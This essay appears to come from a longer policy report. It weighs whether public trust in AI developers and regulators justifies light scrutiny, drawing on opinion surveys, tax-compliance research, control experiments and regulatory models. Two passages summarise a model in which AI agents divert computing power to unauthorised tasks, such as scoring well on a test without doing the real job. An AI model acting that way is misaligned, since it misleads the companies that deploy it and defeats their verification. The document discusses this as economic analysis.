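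Flanders and Nungsari describe two ways that trust in institutions might affect opinions of AI. Someone who trusts her government may welcome AI because she expects officials to keep it under control, while someone who thinks officials are corrupt may welcome it because he hopes a machine will be fairer. A pollster who asked only about AI would count both as trusting, although the second person has no confidence in any regulator. Flanders and Nungsari cannot tell from their data how common either view is, but they cite an earlier study of online content moderation in which people who distrusted humans were sometimes more willing to trust AI.

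In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) note that people's trust in an institution can also stand in for confidence in its AI. A patient may accept an AI diagnosis because she trusts the hospital, even if she has no view about the software. Frontier developers have no such institution to vouch for them. The review also found that hardly any of the studies dealt with artificial general intelligence, so most of this research concerns uses such as diagnosis and policing, where people can picture what might go wrong.

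### Where trust is high

Some countries do have a trusting public. In a 2025 Pew survey, a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 32% did not (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). In India, 89% trusted their country to do so, including 71% who had a lot of trust. The share was about two-thirds or more in Australia, Germany, Indonesia, Israel, the Netherlands and South Africa, but only 22% in Greece. Pew surveyed 28,333 people outside the United States.

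An Indian who trusts India's government still uses models trained by companies in California. Her own government may control how people use them in India, but the American authorities are much better placed to find out what happened during training. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 37% across the 25 countries surveyed trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China.

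In the nine EU countries Pew surveyed, a median of 54% trusted the EU. The EU also has the strongest legal powers over frontier developers, while the United States, where fewer people trust their own government, relies on voluntary testing. If trust led governments to relax scrutiny, we would expect the opposite. However, two cases prove very little, and Pew asked its questions more than a year before the European Commission's AI Office could enforce anything.

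Pew's newer survey covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China more than its rivals to regulate AI (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). Concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). Gallup found a similar division in its survey of 37 countries, where optimism outweighed concern overall but Western countries were very worried (Diego-Rosell, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, 2026).

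High trust in a government's ability to regulate AI may have little to do with the government's record. In 19 of the 25 countries in the 2025 survey, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were also more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece the difference was 35 percentage points. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party also had more trust in their country to regulate AI. IT-Online reported that in the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats did.

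According to Fox News, the share of voters without confidence in federal regulation of AI has hardly changed since 2023, although Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025. This may be because supporters of the two parties changed their minds in opposite directions. Suppose the parties are equally large, and 54% of the governing party's supporters trust the government, compared with 36% of the other party's. Overall trust is then 45% whichever party governs, though many people could change their minds after an election even if regulators did nothing differently.

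This kind of trust is closer to blind than conditional. A Democrat might reply that she had good reason to lose confidence, since Trump's commerce secretary had said the government's testing centre would not regulate AI. But party loyalty would also make her slow to notice if a Democratic administration inspected just as little.

### Does distrust make people want regulation?

Americans distrust AI companies, and 91% of Americans told Quinnipiac that it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. This appears to fit the theory of Aghion and colleagues that distrust creates demand for regulation, but people who trust the companies seem to want rules too. Only 9% of Americans opposed independent safety standards, and even if all of them were among the 24% who trusted company leaders, they would make up less than two-fifths of that group.

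Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested the link more directly. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and asked them to rate their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. The average was above the midpoint in every country, from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. People who thought AI was risky agreed more strongly, as did those who knew more about it. Neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies made a clear difference.

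People who trust their government seem to want about as much regulation of AI as people who don't, but they disagree about who should do it. Lundgren and Tallberg also showed each person nine pairs of hypothetical proposals and asked which proposal in each pair they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they promoted safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. The more people trusted government, the more strongly they preferred government rules to company rules. Trust in technology companies weakened that preference, but even people with high trust in the companies slightly preferred government rules.

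This fits Czeglédi's finding about confidence in government. He also found that people with confidence in companies wanted less intervention, but that effect seems to be missing for AI. A developer that won the public's confidence might therefore gain more say in writing the rules without reducing the demand for them.

When respondents chose between two proposals, those to promote safety won 12 percentage points more often than those to promote innovation. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, safety must have won about 60% of the time. By the same calculation, government rules beat company rules only about 53% of the time. These majorities are much smaller than the 86% who support independent standards when the only stated drawback is slower development. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred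 government rules, Brazilians leaned slightly towards company rules, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

Lundgren and Tallberg's calculation is not enough to dismiss the theory. It compares people who consider AI equally risky. If distrust of companies makes people think AI is riskier, and they want regulation for that reason, the calculation would miss that part of distrust's effect. Aghion and colleagues' theory also concerns distrust of other people in general, which Lundgren and Tallberg asked about but left out of this part of their analysis.

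Comparing whole countries gives some evidence for the theory. Of the four countries with trust figures above, India's respondents have the most trust in their country's ability to regulate AI and the least support for regulation. Respondents in the United States have the least trust and the most support, and those in Germany and South Africa are in between on both. But four countries is a small sample, and they differ in wealth, politics and much else. More than half of the Indian respondents also failed a test of whether they were reading the questions carefully.

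Fear of harm explains the demand for regulation better than distrust does. In the summer of 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about 1,300 Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. "Too little" was the answer of 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative, 57% of those who expected it to be equally positive and negative, and even 43% of those who expected it to be very positive, though that last group is small (7% of the centre's previous survey).

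If fear drives the demand, a regulator that reassured the public about the hazard could weaken support for its own budget, even if the public trusted it no more than before. Roughly this happened to the regulator that wanted forty more inspectors. Lundgren and Tallberg expect regulation to earn more trust if it matches what people want. But their experiment measured which rules people prefer, not whether those rules would increase trust in regulators or companies.

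### From opinion to inspections

Even strong public support may have little effect on legislators. Suppose 860 of a legislator's 1,000 voters support independent safety standards and 90 oppose them. If 1% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents vote on this issue alone, a legislator who supports the standards gains about 9 votes and loses 18. Pollsters who ask only whether people support a rule do not find out how many would change their vote over it.

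Voters worried about AI also need a party that will take up their concern, and neither party clearly had. The AP-NORC poll found that 67% of Americans disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

The elections of November 2026 were the first national test of these opinions since AI became a prominent issue. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Votes against data centres do not show support for testing whether models can help attackers,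 though candidates who win those votes may well support such testing.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation was still much more likely than before. If that is right, public opinion on AI may have mattered less than the election of a party already more willing to regulate. Any bill would need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

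The bills now under discussion include the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Even with a ban, someone would still have to inspect developers to check whether they were complying.

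In all 50 states, more people worry that AI regulation will be too weak than that it will go too far, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by dev.ua. Yet only California and New York have passed laws specifically on frontier developers' safety practices, and neither law lets state inspectors test a model before its release.

Money is another obstacle. The federal testing centre's $10 million a year comes to about three cents per American. In Europe, where the law is much stronger, the AI Office is still waiting for funding for its extra posts. A poll on whether people would pay for more inspectors, and what they would give up for them, would be more informative than another poll on whether guardrails are important.

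Public trust is therefore a poor explanation for light scrutiny in the United States. About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Trump, however, has opposed slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, and that argument for light scrutiny does not depend on anyone trusting the developers.

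## The argument that confidence justifies light scrutiny, premise by premise

A defender of light scrutiny can admit that the public doesn't trust AI developers today and argue that everyone would be better off if it did. Governments should then try to build trust in developers and regulators, because a society that had it could safely check them less. The argument has four premises:

1. When the public trusts regulators and developers, it demands less scrutiny.
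2. Light scrutiny leaves that trust intact.
3. Being trusted makes regulators and developers behave better, or frees money and staff for safety.
4. The hazard is then so low that more scrutiny would cost more than it saves.

If all four premises are true, trust and light scrutiny form a good equilibrium. But trust can also keep inspectors away for decades without making anyone safer, as it did in Japan's nuclear industry. So the argument depends mostly on whether being trusted improves behaviour.

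### Whether trust lowers the demand for scrutiny

A client who trusts her accountant doesn't hire a second one to check his work. Czeglédi's surveys suggest that voters with more trust likewise want less scrutiny of business in general, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear sign of this for AI.

The defender can reply that legislators, not voters, set inspection budgets, and that they spend money where people complain. A woman who trusts the regulator may tell a pollster that AI needs rules, but she won't write to her representative about it. This is plausible, but distrustful people can be just as quiet. Bratspies cites a 2005 survey in which 95% of respondents did not trust the government or industry to manage the risks of nanotechnology, yet the United States never created a separate regulator for it.

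Trust may therefore slightly reduce the pressure for scrutiny, but so can inattention. The difference between trust and inattention matters for the rest of the argument, because a developer has no trust to live up to if nobody is thinking about it.

### Whether trust survives light scrutiny

Inspections can damage trust. In *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*, a review of research on why people pay their taxes, Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008) argue that honest taxpayers may take frequent audits as a sign that the tax office distrusts them, and trust it less in return. Inspections also produce scandals, so a regulator that rarely inspects finds little that would upset the public.

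But Kirchler and colleagues also describe the opposite effect. When a tax office shows that it catches cheats, honest taxpayers trust it more, and fines that are too low make it look weak. They cite a comparison of Chile and Argentina in which credible penalties led to more trust and more compliance.

Calveras, Ganuza and Gómez (2024), in *Regulation, Trust and Corporate Social Responsibility*, explain how enforcement can increase trust in companies as well. In their model, consumers pay extra for goods from a clean factory but cannot see the factory, only news about the firm, which is sometimes bad even when the firm has done nothing wrong. The economists define trust as the probability that consumers forgive the firm after bad news instead of leaving for good. Forgiving preserves a relationship that benefits both sides, but if consumers always forgave, the firm would pollute.

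In a simple example, a clean firm earns 1 a year and gets bad news in 10% of years. Polluting would earn it another 1 a year but raise the chance of bad news to 60%. The firm values each year's earnings at 90% of the previous year's. Consumers can then forgive bad news up to 72% of the time without tempting the firm to pollute. If a regulator's occasional fines would cost a polluter 0.5 a year on average, consumers can forgive bad news up to 88% of the time. A clean firm then loses its customers once in 81 years on average, instead of once in 36.

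Consumers in this model need to know only that the regulator is at work, not what it finds. If the government withdrew the regulator and consumers knew, they would have to become less forgiving. If they didn't know, they would keep forgiving 88% of the time, and the firm would start to pollute.

Calveras and colleagues also compared countries and found more trust where governments enforce regulations effectively and fairly. Aghion and colleagues had found less trust where governments regulate more. Both can be true, because a country may have few rules and enforce them well, or many rules that officials ignore for a bribe. Neither comparison shows causation, but together they suggest that having few inspectors harms trust more than having few rules.

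The defender is right that trust can survive light scrutiny for a long time, especially if the public doesn't know how light it is. But the first serious accident threatens that trust, and Kirchler and colleagues argue that authorities lose trust more easily than they gain it. After an accident, a regulator can at least defend itself by showing people what it checked, but it has little to show if it inspected lightly.

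### Trust as a reason to behave well

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *The Cunning of Trust* (1995) explains how being trusted can improve behaviour. Most people want others to think well of them. A manager who gives a new employee the keys to the shop shows him that she thinks well of him, and his colleagues see it too. If he steals from the till, he loses their good opinion, so he has a new reason to be honest.

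Pettit calls this trait trust-responsiveness, and it requires no particular virtue. Someone who cares only about his reputation may respond to trust as well as a conscientious person does. So trust can be self-fulfilling even among people who aren't especially trustworthy to begin with, as the argument for light scrutiny requires.

However, people lose esteem only for what others find out. An employee who takes ten pounds a week from a till that nobody counts keeps his reputation. If a developer can skip a test without anyone noticing, its desire for esteem gives it a reason to look careful, but not to run the test. Writing a good safety framework might earn it as much admiration as carrying one out well.

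The defender can fairly reply that somebody nearly always notices. The engineers know which tests the company skipped, and managers care what their engineers think of them. But what insiders know affects the company's wider reputation only if they are free to talk about it, and OpenAI's departing employees were not free to do so until 2024. Laws that protect whistleblowers would strengthen Pettit's mechanism, but they are also a form of scrutiny.

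The person being trusted must also recognise the trust. The employee feels honoured because his manager could have kept the keys. If a legislature declines to fund inspectors because the money has other uses, it isn't expressing trust in developers, and they have no reason to think it is.

### The hidden costs of control

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether control discourages people in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students in Zurich anonymously. One student, the agent, began with 120 points, and the other, the principal, began with none. The agent could give up any number of points, and the principal received two for each. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or insist on a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the experiment. The average results were:

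| Minimum available to the principal | Agent gives if left free | Agent gives if the principal insists | Principals who insisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 48% |

A purely selfish agent gives nothing when left free and the minimum when the principal requires one, so requiring a minimum can only help a principal who faces such an agent. But many agents were not selfish, and they gave less when the principal required a minimum. With a minimum of 5, principals who trusted the agent could expect to earn about 50 points, compared with about 24 for those who imposed the minimum. Many agents explained that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

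The defender of light scrutiny can draw support from this experiment, but weak control did the most damage in it. A minimum of 5 insulted the agents and secured very little from them, while a minimum of 20 secured almost as much as they would have given freely. If developers reacted in the same way, a few superficial inspections could be worse than either thorough inspections or none.

How much a minimum offends people also depends on who imposes it. Agents gave considerably more when the experimenters had set the minimum than when the principal had chosen it. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* likewise found, in an experiment with an added investor, that control did less harm when it came through impersonal rules. A surprise inspection of one company might imply suspicion of it, but a law that puts every frontier developer through the same tests does not.

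The effect may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, and their results largely conflicted with the original ones. Control still put some people off, but usually not enough to cancel out its benefits. It would therefore be unwise to design a regulator around the average from the original experiment.

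### Cooperative regulation

The most practical case for trusting companies comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. They argue that a regulator should start with persuasion, because most companies will usually comply if someone explains the problem and gives them time to fix it. Treating them all as criminals wastes money and makes them resentful. If a company does not respond, the regulator warns it, then fines it, then prosecutes it, and finally takes away its licence. When the company reforms, the regulator goes back to persuasion.

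Ayres and Braithwaite draw this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because it should be enough in most cases. Persuasion works partly because companies know about the harsher penalties at the top, such as being closed down. A regulator with that power rarely has to use it, while one that can only persuade may find that companies stop listening. The European Commission's approach to AI looks similar on paper, since it prefers technical dialogue but can fine a developer or have its model withdrawn. The US testing centre can only use persuasion.

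The regulator also has to know when to become stricter, so it still needs inspections. As in Lukyanov's model, the threat of stricter treatment deters a company only if the company is likely enough to be caught and cares enough about the future. A developer racing its rivals may care mainly about the next few months.

Braithwaite and Toni Makkai later studied how inspectors treated Australian nursing homes, in *Trust and Compliance* (1994). Homes whose managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy tended to comply better at later inspections. This is among the best evidence for the defender, because it concerns organisations rather than students allocating points in an experiment. The managers might have felt trusted because their homes were already improving, but the result fits the experiments on control.

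But the inspectors still went through the home. They showed trust in how they spoke to the managers and interpreted small lapses. An AI regulator could likewise listen to a developer's explanation before assuming bad faith, while checking its tests as closely as ever. So the study supports friendly scrutiny, which may be as thorough as the hostile kind.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that friendly regulators would grow too close to the companies they oversaw. They proposed giving public interest groups access to the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations, and the power to take companies to court. These groups would watch the regulator, which needed closer watching the friendlier it was with companies.

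### Trust and power at the tax office

Tax offices have tried to replace checking with trust for longer than most regulators have. In Kirchler and colleagues' account, people pay either because they think the tax office has the power to catch and punish them, or because they trust it, meaning they believe it is well-intentioned and works for the common good. If a tax office has neither power nor trust, people evade as much as they can, and more of either leads them to pay more.

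Trust and power each matter most when the other is scarce. If everybody trusted the tax office completely, they would all pay without any audits, and if its power were complete, they would all pay however much they hated it. A tax office that people trust can therefore do with fewer auditors, which seems to support the defender's case for light scrutiny.

A good deal of evidence supports this account. Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations*, asked 14,509 people how they would behave in imaginary countries whose tax authorities were more or less trusted and more or less powerful. Both trust and power made people more willing to pay, and each made less difference when the other was high. *Trust, Power, and Tax Compliance* reports similar results from a survey of 476 self-employed people, who have more chances to evade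 than employees do. These studies rely on what people say they would do or have done, and people who evade taxes have reason not to be frank about it.

However, in their "slippery slope" account, Kirchler and colleagues expect compliance to be stable only where trust or power is complete, which never happens in practice. Otherwise, it tends to decline. If trust falls a little, taxpayers see a routine audit as an accusation and feel entitled to hide money. The tax office responds with a more thorough audit, which taxpayers resent even more. An upward spiral is possible but harder to start. On this view, high trust with few auditors lasts only if the tax office keeps working to maintain it.

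The public also has a different role in this research than in the argument about AI. Taxpayers must obey the rules, and the trust that matters is their trust in the authority that enforces them. The equivalent for AI would be developers' trust in the regulator. A developer that expects fair treatment from the European Commission's AI Office may well report its problems sooner, but this has little to do with whether the general public trusts the Office.

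A few tax authorities have made explicit bargains with companies. *Cooperative tax compliance* (Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher, 2014) mentions several European schemes with names such as "horizontal monitoring" and "enhanced relationships". In the Dutch version, which began in 2005, a company agrees to tell the tax office about doubtful arrangements in advance and to keep good internal controls. In return, the tax office settles questions quickly and does fewer audits afterwards. This is probably the nearest working example of what the defender proposes, but the company earns the lighter treatment by revealing more than the law would otherwise require. The tax office's trust depends on that disclosure, and it still scrutinises the company, but earlier.

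### From people to companies

Falk and Kosfeld's agents had no competitors, so an agent who gave 25 points kept 95 and lost nothing more by being generous. A developer that spends an extra three months on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even managers who want to deserve the public's trust are less free to act on that wish. Companies also replace their managers, and the new ones may feel no obligation to live up to the trust the public placed in their predecessors.

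Sophisticated taxpayers react to scrutiny differently from others. Kirchler and colleagues cite an experiment in which Minnesota warned a random group of taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. Low- and middle-income people then paid more tax, but high-income people paid less. Joel Slemrod and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suggested that wealthy people and their advisers treated the audit as a negotiation and opened with a low offer. Frontier developers also have expensive lawyers, and may respond to trust and threats more like the wealthy taxpayers than like the students in Zurich.

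Still, companies consist of people, and the research on individuals probably applies to those people. A safety engineer whose employer makes her document every decision for a regulator may stop raising concerns that aren't on the form. If the regulator treats her as a fellow professional, she may call it when something worries her. A company with a hundred engineers who would make that call is likely to be safer than one with none, even if its directors think only about profit.

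Also, a principal in the experiment does well if agents give a lot on average, but the hazard from AI may depend mainly on the least careful developer. Suppose that, when trusted, five of six developers are very careful and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, while the sixth takes advantage and has a 10% chance. Under strict control, all six would be moderately careful, with a 0.5% chance each. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 10% with trust and 3% with control, even though five of the six developers are more careful when trusted.

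Trust might also help by saving money. A developer that fills in fewer forms can move staff to safety research, and some surely would, but it can also move them to building the next model. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, models companies that give work to AI agents. The agents divert some of their computing power to unauthorised tasks, such as scoring well on a test without doing the job properly. The more they divert, the greater the risk of a loss that hits every company. Each owner treats that shared risk as unaffected by its own choices. Shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off, but only if the companies do it together. If the same is true of frontier developers, money saved on compliance will not all go to safety unless something besides trust directs it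 there.

### Whether more scrutiny is worth its cost

Scrutiny does have drawbacks. Testing takes expensive staff and computing power, and it delays products that would benefit people. It also favours large companies, because a $50 million review takes 0.1% of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion a year, but half that of one that earns $100 million.

Data protection law provides some evidence on this point. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store around the time the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Most apps come from tiny teams, though, and lawmakers can place lighter duties on small companies. California's frontier AI law, for example, reserves its heavier duties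 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Whether heavier scrutiny is worthwhile depends on how likely a serious flaw is and how much harm it would cause. Suppose that a thorough review of a new model costs society $1 billion, mostly through delay, and that a serious flaw would cause $100 billion of harm. Light scrutiny would catch the flaw 5% of the time, and a thorough review 80%. The thorough review would therefore prevent an extra $75 billion of harm per flawed model on average, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above about 1.3%.

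Trust justifies light scrutiny in this example only if the chance of a flaw is above 1.3% without trust and below 1.3% with it. If the chance would be 1% anyway, light scrutiny is the best policy whether or not there is trust. If it would be 10% without trust, trust would have to cut it by a factor of almost eight. If the loss from delay were ten times as large, the threshold would rise to about 13%, and the defender could justify light scrutiny without appealing to trust. Many real arguments for light scrutiny are probably of this kind, and they should be judged on their estimates of that loss.

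Someone also has to find out whether the chance is below 1.3%. Even if every thorough review were perfect, a regulator would need about 220 in a row that found no serious flaw to be 95% sure. At thirty frontier models a year, that would take more than seven years, and the developers would have to stay equally careful throughout. Light scrutiny would take far longer because its clean results are weak evidence. So a government could reasonably move from heavy scrutiny to light, but it would struggle to justify starting with light scrutiny on the grounds that the hazard is low.

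But more scrutiny does not always help. In Pinter's model, if every company simply spends more on verifying its AI agents, the agents do more useful work, companies compete for people to work alongside the agents, and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, so the agents go back to some of their unauthorised tasks. This offsets part of the gain, and people may end up no better off. The model leaves out deliberate misuse by outsiders, though, so it offers little evidence about tests for cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

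### A safety rule that lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) provides the best theoretical warning against careless regulation. It models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it, for instance to answer medical questions. The developer sets the model's initial level of safety, the specialist may raise it, and the two share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product.

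Suppose the developer brings safety to s and the specialist then raises it to t. With equal shares and simple numbers, the developer earns t − s² and the specialist earns t − (t − s)². Without regulation, the specialist does best by adding 0.5 whatever s is, and the developer does best by setting s at 0.5, so the final product has a safety of 1.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.8, which is lower than its current level. This rule makes the product less safe than it was without the rule. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.8 even if the model arrives with no safety work. By doing none, the developer saves 0.25 in costs and loses only 0.2 in revenue. It therefore leaves the specialist to bring the product up to 0.8 alone.

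| Rule | Developer's safety work | Safety of the final product | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, a minimum below 0.75 for the specialist changes nothing, one between 0.75 and 1 makes the product less safe, and one above 1 makes it safer. The combination in the last row leaves both companies richer than with no rule. Each had been doing too little because the other received half the benefit, and the rule commits both to doing more.

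Laufer and colleagues show that regulating only specialists can backfire in a wide range of conditions. This is a serious objection to the popular idea of regulating how people use AI but not the developers of general-purpose models. It does little to support light scrutiny of frontier developers, because the problem in their model comes from exempting the developer.

A rule can backfire only if the developer was also doing some safety work voluntarily. In the model, the developer does this work because customers pay more for a safer product. But customers probably pay nothing for some kinds of safety, such as protection against someone else's chemical weapon. The developer may have been doing very little of that work, so a rule would have little voluntary effort to displace. Laufer and colleagues also assume that companies always obey the rules, so their model addresses how high to set a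 standard and for whom, not how many inspectors should check compliance.

### Banks, taxpayers and AI

The idea that confidence can justify itself is most convincing for banks and fairly convincing for taxes. AI oversight differs from both in several respects:

| | Bank deposits | Tax compliance | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour sets the outcome? | Depositors and bank managers | Taxpayers | Developers, and people who misuse their models |
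| Does belief change the hazard? | Yes, because a run can ruin a sound bank | Partly, because people who trust the tax office pay more willingly | Only if it changes what developers or regulators do |
| How fast does failure show? | A run shows within hours or days, bad loans over years | At an audit, if there is one | At an incident, possibly long after release |
| Can it be undone? | Usually, with emergency loans or insurance payments | Usually, by collecting the tax later with interest | Sometimes, but not after a disaster or once outsiders have copied a model |
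| Does a past record still apply? | Fairly well, while the bank holds similar loans | Fairly well, because income and habits change slowly | Poorly, because the next model has new abilities |

The first row explains most of the others. Depositors both hold the belief and make it true, because they decide whether to leave their money in the bank. Taxpayers also act on their own opinion of the tax office. But the public's confidence in a frontier AI model doesn't change what the model can do.

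Expectations might directly affect some AI hazards, but not necessarily the public's expectations. In Pinter's model, a common loss would cut companies' profits but not an AI agent's score on its unauthorised task. An agent that predicts such a loss therefore gains less from useful work and diverts more computing power, which makes the loss more likely. Both low and high diversion can be equilibria, as calm and panic can at a bank. When Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, their central estimates implied only one equilibrium, with little diversion. Even if there were two, reassuring voters would not move the agents from one to the other.

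The ability to repair mistakes matters as much as how beliefs work. A central bank can lend to a sound bank overnight, and a tax office that trusted the wrong people can send them a bill, so governments can experiment with trust in both areas without much harm. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw an AI model, but the order doesn't remove copies already downloaded or stolen.

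### What trust can still do

Trust makes oversight work better, even if it cannot replace inspections. According to research that Bratspies cites, people are more willing to accept unfavorable decisions when they trust the decision-maker. A developer that trusts a regulator's judgment is less likely to spend a year in court over a delayed release. The regulator can then put the money it saves on legal fees toward more testing.

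People also tell a regulator more when they trust it. In 1975 the FAA set up a scheme for pilots to report their own near misses, but they were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. The following year it handed the scheme to NASA, which removes names from the reports and has no power to penalise anyone. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have since sent in well over a million reports. Kirchler and colleagues similarly argue that whistleblowers strengthen a tax office they trust by telling it where to look.

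AI regulators need this kind of help. The laws in California and New York make large developers report serious incidents, but engineers may see many smaller warnings first. An engineer is unlikely to volunteer them to an official she expects to leak her name or misunderstand the problem. A regulator with a good reputation will also find it easier to recruit engineers, who could earn far more at the companies it oversees. In all these cases, trust helps the regulator scrutinize developers better, and the people whose trust matters most work in the industry.

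Distrust, however, can deprive a competent regulator of funding. After 2010 Congress repeatedly cut the budget of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In 2013 the agency admitted that it had singled out conservative groups for extra questions when they applied for tax exemption, which further angered its critics in Congress. The Congressional Budget Office reported in *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* (2020) that between 2010 and 2018 the agency's funding fell by 20% after inflation, its staff by 22%, and the share of individual tax returns it examined by 46%.

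Distrust of the IRS helped reduce the number of audits, though Congress was also cutting many other budgets at the time. This counts against the expectation that confidence brings light scrutiny and distrust brings heavy scrutiny. The drop in audits benefited people who cheated on their taxes, whatever they thought of the IRS. If legislators lost confidence in an AI regulator, they could cut its budget too, leaving it less able to scrutinize developers just as frontier models were becoming more dangerous.
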